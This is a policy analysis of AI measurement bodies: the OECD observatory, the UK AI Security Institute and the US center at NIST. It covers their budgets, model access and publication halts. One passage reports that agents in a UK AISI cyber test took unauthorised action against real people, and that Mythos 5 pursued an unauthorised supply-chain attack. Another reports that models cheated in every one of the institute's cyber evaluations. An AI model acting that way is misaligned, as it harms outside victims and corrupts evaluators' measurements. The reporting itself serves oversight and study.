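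The US government has since reduced its overall support for international organisations. The State Department account that pays American dues had $1.56 billion for 2024 and $854 million for 2025, according to the *Contributions to International Organizations Congressional Notification*. The 2025 figure excludes $202 million that Congress cancelled and another $521 million that the administration proposed to cancel. The account covers many organisations, so the 45% fall does not show how much of its OECD dues the United States paid.

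The OECD was not among the 66 international organisations that President Trump ordered the US to leave in January 2026. The Center for Global Development calculates that the US has now left 22 of the 160 organisations it reported funding in 2023, and that those 22 accounted for about 4% of the spending. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration asked Congress for 29.1% less for the State Department and related programmes in 2027 than Congress had approved for 2026. The House passed its own version of the 2027 funding bill on July 15, 2026.

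A country can also remain a member and pay only part of its dues. The United States paid about 63% of its 2025 contribution to the Organization of American States while remaining a member, according to Legis1. If it did the same at the OECD, the organisation would lose about 7% of its assessed dues. That would be manageable, and far less serious than the loss of its main donor would be for Epoch AI. A complete withdrawal would cost the OECD about a fifth of its assessed dues, and the other members would have to decide whether to pay more or cut programmes, with no guarantee that they would protect the observatory.

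### A university and an intergovernmental body

Stanford can change the Index quickly. It added separate chapters on science and medicine in 2026 without asking any government to agree. The OECD has to get more people to agree. It launched its incident monitor in 2023, published its definition of an incident in May 2024 and began applying that definition in November. Other organisations can also adopt the definition, and Stanford and McKinsey already use it in part of their survey.

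Once the OECD has settled on a method, however, it can publish much faster than Stanford. The monitor adds events every day, usually within four days of the first reports. It can do this because the OECD does not verify each story and tells readers not to treat the results as its members' official views. Governments would probably insist on a slower process if every entry counted as their own finding.

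The AI Index appears once a year, which is often enough to track laws, patents and university degrees, since they change slowly, but not the best AI models. The 2026 edition compares GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, but by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between editions. The Index can record that growth afterwards, but a government that needs a current value has to go to METR or Epoch.

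Governments have agreed to fund the OECD as a permanent organisation, but they have not agreed to fund this particular monitor. A wealthy university backs the AI Index, but HAI could shrink or end it if gifts fell or HAI's priorities changed. Stanford shares the data behind the report's charts and lets anyone copy the report, but the licence does not allow others to publish an altered version. The OECD lets anyone adapt its incident-reporting framework if they credit the original and identify their changes. A successor could therefore keep using the framework, but it would need its own contract for the news to continue the daily count.

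## The UK AI Security Institute: public money and voluntary access

Unlike the AI Index and the OECD's observatory, UK AISI mostly runs its own tests, some on models that the public cannot yet use. It has far more money than Epoch AI had in 2025, under a spending plan that runs until March 2030. But no law requires developers to give it access to their models, and ministers could close it without an Act of Parliament.

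### From taskforce to institute

The British government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, with an initial £100 million, to bring people who understood the most advanced models into government. That November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024 the technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that two years later the institute had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. The first count covers only technical staff, so the institute as a whole probably grew by less than the difference between the two.

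Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), said the institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

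He could do this because the institute is a directorate of his department, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it, not a separate legal body. The campaign group ControlAI says the government has promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the institute still had no statutory power, as IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports.

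The AI minister's departments have changed too. Kanishka Narayan was in DSIT in January 2026, but by September he was in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address list on a letter by Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. Liam Byrne, who chairs that committee, was complaining that UK AISI had left a request to meet MPs unconfirmed for almost two months. UK AISI has no statute and so no legal duties of its own to Parliament. MPs have to rely on its cooperation, much as it relies on cooperation from AI developers.

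### £60 million a year until 2030

DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The plan is long by the standards of this field, but Parliament approves government spending one year at a time, and an election is due by August 2029, before the plan ends. DSIT calls the figures a guide and keeps the right to move money between years or away from programmes that perform poorly.

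The plan was meant to maintain current operations, but it may not provide enough money to do so. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is a sixth less than that year's budget. Testing is also becoming more expensive. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity, because the models succeed more often when they have longer to work.

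In October 2026 the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify the period the money covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. The industry body techUK, which had lobbied for an increase, called it a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

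Not all of this money pays for measurement. UK AISI supports METR, for example, and runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control. In February 2026 the project announced grants to 60 teams and said its total funding, including money from partners, was £27 million.

### Six or eight times the American budget

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, the US testing center. Four months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the British budget at about eight times the US one.

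Most of the difference comes from a loan. Both count the $10 million that CAISI receives each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI is drawing over two years, and so reaches $15 million. The two comparisons also seem to use different British years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the possible ratios are:

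| UK AISI's budget | Against $10 million | Against $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million in 2025/26 ($88.6 million) | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| £60 million in 2026/27 ($80.5 million) | 8.1 | 5.4 |

The "almost six" ratio fits the older British budget and the American total with the loan, while "one-eighth" fits the current British budget and the American total without it. Using the current British budget and including the loan gives a ratio of 5.4, which is the best estimate of what the two bodies can spend this year, though neither article gives it. The eightfold ratio is a better guide to lasting support because the loan covers only two years. Neither article's ratio includes the new British money. With £100 million a year, UK AISI would have more than 13 times CAISI's regular $10 million.

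If UK AISI has about 100 employees, CAISI has around 30, based on Transformer's staff ratio. Transformer also reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Differences in funding and staff may partly explain this, but developers also choose which outside findings to include in their system cards.

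### How the institute gets its models

Developers voluntarily let UK AISI test their models. The institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The public knows much less about other developers. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from DeepMind. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore has no list of models to compare with the published results, so a developer could stop cooperating without anyone outside noticing.

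The institute sometimes gets an unfinished version of a model. Its tests of whether models would act against their users' intentions included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which might have behaved differently from the version Anthropic later sold. It has also tested the monitors that companies use internally to watch their own models. How early the institute gets access is harder to establish. In April 2026, ministers cited its results on Mythos about a week after Anthropic announced the model, so the institute probably had it before the announcement.

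UK AISI's terms on publication are less clear than METR's. Its summaries of its agreements with DeepMind and Microsoft describe shared research but don't mention any right to review or hold back results. The government refuses to name the models being tested, which at least protects a developer that wants to keep an unreleased model secret.

The institute's access to models was poor at first. It reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but the first results it published in May covered only models already available to the public. Eight days later the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By the end of the year the institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, jointly with its American counterpart. In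 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable early, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

That September, Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time by not giving it Claude Mythos 5.1, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until the US government had tested them. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to MPs. He said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which he credited to the institute's "trusted relationships", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

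The US government withdrew its request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been available to its American users for almost six weeks.

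Developers may also be cautious about giving testers access to a dangerous model, because they need to trust the testers to contain it. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. It also tightened the security of its test systems but acknowledged that work remained.

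### One Trends Report so far

UK AISI published its first broad account of AI progress, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, in fields that include cybersecurity. It presents aggregated results from tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

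The word "inaugural" implies a second edition, but the institute's list of publications had none by late October 2026. An annual edition would not have been late until December. If the institute never publishes one, an outsider would struggle to write it, because the aggregated results do not give each model's score, which a successor would need to link its own tests to the old ones.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* sensibly describes the report's findings as results of controlled tests, not as a forecast or an assessment of present real-world risks.

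### The length of cyber tasks

The institute's best-known series resembles METR's time horizon but uses only cybersecurity tasks. In May 2026, the institute explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it had shortened its estimate of how long the length of tasks models can complete takes to double, from about eight months to 4.7. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one. The newest models were ahead of both trends.

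Ministers had already used the series in public. In April, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* put the doubling time at four months. The shorter time may reflect Mythos, which the institute had just found to be substantially better at cyber attacks than any earlier model. The ministers wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling at this rate, but the institute describes its set of tasks as narrow and measures only their length. A business leader could easily have concluded that AI was improving this fast at everything.

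To continue this series, an outsider would need the institute's computing limit and its rules for scoring cheating, as well as its tasks. UK AISI has shown that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. A successor with a different limit could therefore find a different doubling time even if it tested the same models. Cheating also complicates the measurements, as it did for METR. The institute found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the trend depends partly on how staff score runs in which a model broke the rules.

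The institute's attack simulations are easier to follow from one model to the next. In March 2026 it reported on seven language models in two custom-built cyber ranges, simulated environments where an agent must carry out a long sequence of steps. It then published separate evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and of GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Because these later results name the models, others can compare them with results from other tests. Repeating the evaluations would require the ranges and, for results from before a launch, the same version of the model.

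UK AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. This series would probably be the easiest to keep going, although developers could still withdraw the closed models used for comparison.

If the institute closed, much of its software would remain available. It has released Inspect, the platform that METR also uses, along with tools for analysing results and part of the code behind its evaluations. Others could use this code to set up similar tests quickly, but they would also need the institute's tasks and records to continue its series of results.

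### Should access be a legal right?

One argument for a law is that developers can easily refuse access. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. A Commons committee has since listed the lack of powers to access models as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

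OpenAI now also supports mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones. This gives OpenAI an obvious interest in the proposal, but does not make the proposal wrong. A rule that applied to every large developer would also help trackers, because no developer could gain an advantage by being the one that refused assessment.

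Ministers have so far defended voluntary cooperation. Asked in October 2025 to assess the effect of making tests before release compulsory, Narayan replied that the institute already evaluated models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that at a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, Microsoft's representative called Britain's approach a sensible start and Meta's described the institute as "a global thought leader". Their praise is weak evidence that the approach works, because companies have reason to like an arrangement that lets them refuse access.

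A better argument for voluntary access is that a company legally obliged to hand over a model might do so reluctantly and provide only what the law specified. Evaluators also benefit from versions with fewer safeguards and from engineers who answer questions promptly. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* raises a different worry, that if every government writes its own standards, developers will face overlapping and inconsistent tests. Each extra set of tests would also take up some of the short period between the end of training and the launch.

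Supporters of a law disagree about who should be the regulator. ControlAI wants to give the role to UK AISI. The Commons committee prefers a separate body that could delay or prohibit a release, with the institute providing technical evidence. The committee's design looks safer for the published series. If a score from the institute could directly block a product, developers would have much more reason to dispute its methods and hold back information. A separate regulator would not remove that pressure, since it would use the institute's evidence, but the institute's scientists would not have to decide whether to block a release.

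A British law giving the institute a right of access would have been hard to enforce for Mythos 5.1. The most obvious way to enforce such a right is to make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there would have been no British sale to block. A company could also face a British demand for a model and an American request to withhold it, and it would probably comply with the government of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. A statute could still protect the institute from its own ministers, and it would help whenever a developer refused access for commercial reasons.

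The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and no proposal since then would make access compulsory. In October, Narayan announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI little chance of becoming law without government backing.

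Around the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted countries to agree on AI safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. One of these safeguards would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In the meantime, he has offered developers the institute's help in evaluating their models, though they are free to decline it.

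## The US center at NIST: three names, changing directors, and a halt to publication

CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, also tests models before the public can use them. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, although it could continue testing. The gap in publication therefore began with that instruction rather than with a developer withdrawing access.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

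NIST set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House and hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world", according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki with machine-written summaries. The institute ran joint tests with UK AISI later that year.

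Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order had also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. The institute survived, but it had no part in an AI summit in Paris early that year. In late May the administration planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which omitted "safety".

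Lutnick told the center to focus on what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and argue against foreign rules that burdened American companies. The Commerce Department kept the center inside NIST. The Associated Press reports that the center has lost staff but doesn't say how many.

The center kept signing voluntary agreements with developers after the change of president. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allowed CAISI to test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other agencies could take part. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations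 under its agreements with developers, some on still-unreleased models.

The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website that month without explanation, according to Transformer. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the removal to White House officials who were completing an executive order on AI. The removal did not cancel the agreements, but it took away the official description of what the companies had agreed to.

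### One director for four days, another for three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House forced him out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration.

Chris Fall took over later that month. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His resignation became public on July 20. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

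In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. The evidence is much stronger for Burns than for Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director three weeks after he was sworn in at NIST. He still held both jobs on November 8, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader. By then almost sixteen weeks had passed, instead of the promised few.

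A director can protect a measurement series by keeping staff on the same tests from one model to the next and by defending the results to the rest of the government. A director who also runs NIST has less time to do either.

### The order to stop publishing

Trump signed the executive order on June 2. A letter from Sen. Budd's office (2026) summarises the parts that mattered most to CAISI. The order told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Testing was voluntary. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they shared a model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory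 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. The Journal linked the change to the administration's national security concerns about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could carry out cyberattacks. A White House spokeswoman described the administration's AI policy as a joint effort by many agencies.

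Some officials objected that the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center's powers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that excessive testing by any agency could slow the release of models.

Although Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported a larger role for the NSA, he asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

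### What appeared before and after the order

Accounts of the halt seem to contradict one another, partly because they describe different months and different kinds of publication.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| November 2025 | CAISI evaluates Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
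| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| July 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| July 23 | CAISI and UK AISI publish a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| August 12 | The two institutes update the Kimi K3 assessment |
| August 13 | Khanna complains that CAISI has stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship |
| October 28 | Scale AI publishes a chemistry benchmark developed with the center |
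| November 8 | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research |
| By November 15 | The center publishes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing |
| November 24 | The center publishes draft guidance on testing how much AI helps its users |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the Wall Street Journal's report. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives July 8 as the date the center finished its work and July 17 as the publication date. The halt therefore either had exceptions or at least partly ended within about six weeks.

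The administration has not explained which. It may have meant to withhold only results on American models, particularly those developers had shared in confidence. But all the assessments CAISI is known to have published in the year before the halt were of Chinese models, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, so an order limited to American models would have changed little that the public could see. It seems more likely that officials stopped all publication in June and then allowed some reports on Chinese models in July, perhaps after complaints such as Budd's.

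Khanna correctly complained that those July reports left out findings on censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, cyber ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI may still have run the tests, and the plan gave it discretion over whether to publish the results.

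By November the Associated Press was right about assessments of individual models, because NIST had published no new ones in the three and a half months since July 23. The center appears to have gone about as long without publishing one before May, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a ban. The reported order in June is much stronger evidence.

The Associated Press overstated the halt when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. A NIST list of AI news shows that by mid-November the center had issued guidance on preparing for incidents in training and testing. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance until February 22. ("Uplift" is the extra help a person gets from an AI system, and "SI" is explained below.) Such documents can help others test models, but they add no values to any series.

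The center's partners can also still publish. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, worked with the center on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often answered questions even when they identified the information as potentially dangerous. The partnership began in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. The partnership gives the public some results, but Scale decides whether to repeat the measurement and has a commercial interest in more testing.

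### The series that the halt interrupted

CAISI's assessments of Chinese models contain the beginnings of a useful series, which compares the best American and Chinese models over time. The center combines scores from many benchmarks with item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten times its odds of solving a task. In general,

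odds ratio = 10^(D / 400)

where D is the difference in points. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead has a 76% chance and one 400 points ahead has a 91% chance.

In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, putting it about six months behind the American frontier. In cyber capabilities GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of about four months. Both estimates agree well with UK AISI's finding of four to seven months. CAISI didn't need permission to test GLM-5.2 because it downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

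The assessment also let readers check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's own PortBench, which tests how well models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers cannot train on PortBench's problems because CAISI keeps them private. If CAISI had not published its results, few outsiders could have run this check themselves.

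The Kimi K3 result fits less well into the series. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based the model's overall cyber score on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity, so the interval for Kimi K3 is wider. Even GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench changed between the two July publications, from 21.4% to 24%. The second publication does not explain the change, which could come from different settings.

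A simulated attack on a company network gave a clearer comparison. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

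CAISI has published no new value in its general-ability series since its assessment of GLM-5.2. On November 24, the center's page at NIST still showed that assessment under news and updates. The staff could extend the series whenever a Chinese company releases a new open-weight model, if officials let them publish the result.

### Results that exist but stay inside the government

If a developer refuses access, there is no result to publish. CAISI, however, had already completed more than 40 evaluations of developers' models by May. If it has kept good records, it could publish the old scores in a few years and fill part of the gap, even for models that no longer exist. Officials can use the results in the meantime.

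Outsiders cannot tell how much they are missing, because NIST gave the total in May without listing the models. Some of the 40 tests may be repeats on one model, and a test of an unfinished version would not count as a measurement of the final one. Unlike METR at Anthropic, CAISI's staff do not appear to have the right to disclose that someone has withheld part of their findings.

Publishing late would also remove much of the benefit. A government body that finds a sudden jump in AI ability can warn companies and legislators in time for them to act, while a score published two years later is mainly useful to historians and forecasters.

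The administration has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal to attackers which weaknesses the model finds easily, or to competitors how far ahead a company is. Developers might also refuse to supply versions without safeguards if they expected the results to become public. These are reasons to withhold test problems, successful attacks and perhaps the names of unreleased models.

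They are weaker as a reason to withhold every score. Weeks after the halt began, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gave results for American models with some safeguards turned off, including a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, without describing any working attacks. The report also revealed that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused to help on ten exploit-development tasks. That information is more useful to a criminal than a score for a model that only selected organisations can use. Publishing it was still sensible because defenders needed the warning, and it shows that officials can accept some risk to inform the public.

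### $10 million a year, and a bill for more

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. With its temporary loan, it can spend about $15 million this year. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the center could use more because the experts it needs can easily earn higher salaries in the private sector.

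The main proposal to increase the center's funding is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from the Republican representative Jay Obernolte. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is double the regular appropriation but only a third more than the center can spend this year with the loan.

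Obernolte thinks the center needs about $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources also cited a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, currently $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, would have supported the $100 million.

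An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, so the center would still depend on an appropriation each year. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, and Congress was late with at least part of its spending legislation. Senators did not release their proposal for another department, Homeland Security, until November 12. In November, the Associated Press still put the center's funding at $10 million a year, so any increase for 2027 had apparently not arrived.

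The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would have to assess trends in American and foreign AI and do research to benchmark systems over time. It could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. These provisions would make it easier to maintain a series of measurements.

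A clause headed "Optional publication" would let the director publish an evaluation if he or she considered it appropriate, but would not require publication. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it. Testing would remain voluntary, and the center would have no power to regulate. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and nothing in the text would stop the White House from pressing the director not to publish, as officials did in June.

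The bill would also help by giving the center a legal basis that a president could not cancel by revoking an order, and a place in White House discussions of AI policy. Congress would receive a yearly report comparing American and foreign AI, which could preserve part of the series even if the center published nothing else. But the law would expire after five years. If it took effect in December 2026, it would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money.

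The bill had not reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte said that he might combine it with related bills for a vote in December. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its backing from both parties improves its chances in the next Congress, but members are also considering a bill that would make reviews before release compulsory and assign them to the NSA. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced that bill on November 10. It would secure access to models but probably give more of the results to an agency that publishes little.

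### CAISSI and the move towards the White House

By October 12 the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's duties changed very little. NIST's current list closely follows the Commerce Department's 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

A change in who directs the staff could matter more. On October 12, CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

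A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run it when he told it to stop publishing in June. The claim warrants some caution because it lets the department present a loss of control as its own idea.

Four weeks later the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports agree on the direction of the change, but they leave unclear whether the three officials have formally moved.

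People who favour the move think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. According to Transformer, the center's tests seem to have had little effect on the government's decisions about export controls on Anthropic's models, and companies and other agencies have no duty to act on its findings. Staff who work beside the president's advisers would have a better chance of getting test results used in decisions.

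Critics fear that the White House could change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and neglects consumers' interests, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that officials have altered a result. But they have already decided what the center may publish, and the new arrangement would bring its staff closer to them.

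To coordinate better without secrecy, the center could brief the White House first and publish a score later, after removing dangerous details. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the halt by September 1, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month and that several have promised investigations of AI policy. From January, Democratic-led committees will be able to subpoena the center's records.

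## When access to models stopped in 2026

CAISI kept testing models after officials told it to stop publishing. In other cases in 2026, a government, a developer or a tester stopped the testing itself.

| Period | Who stopped it | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 30 | US Commerce Department, by an order to Anthropic | All customers' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The department lifted the order |
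| July 23 to August 31 at the latest | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Anthropic resumed them under new conditions |
| From July 28 | UK AISI | Its own related cyber tests | It tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in early September |
| From late September | OpenAI | Tool-using training, evaluation and inference with its most capable models | OpenAI tied the return of training to new safeguards |

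### The June export order

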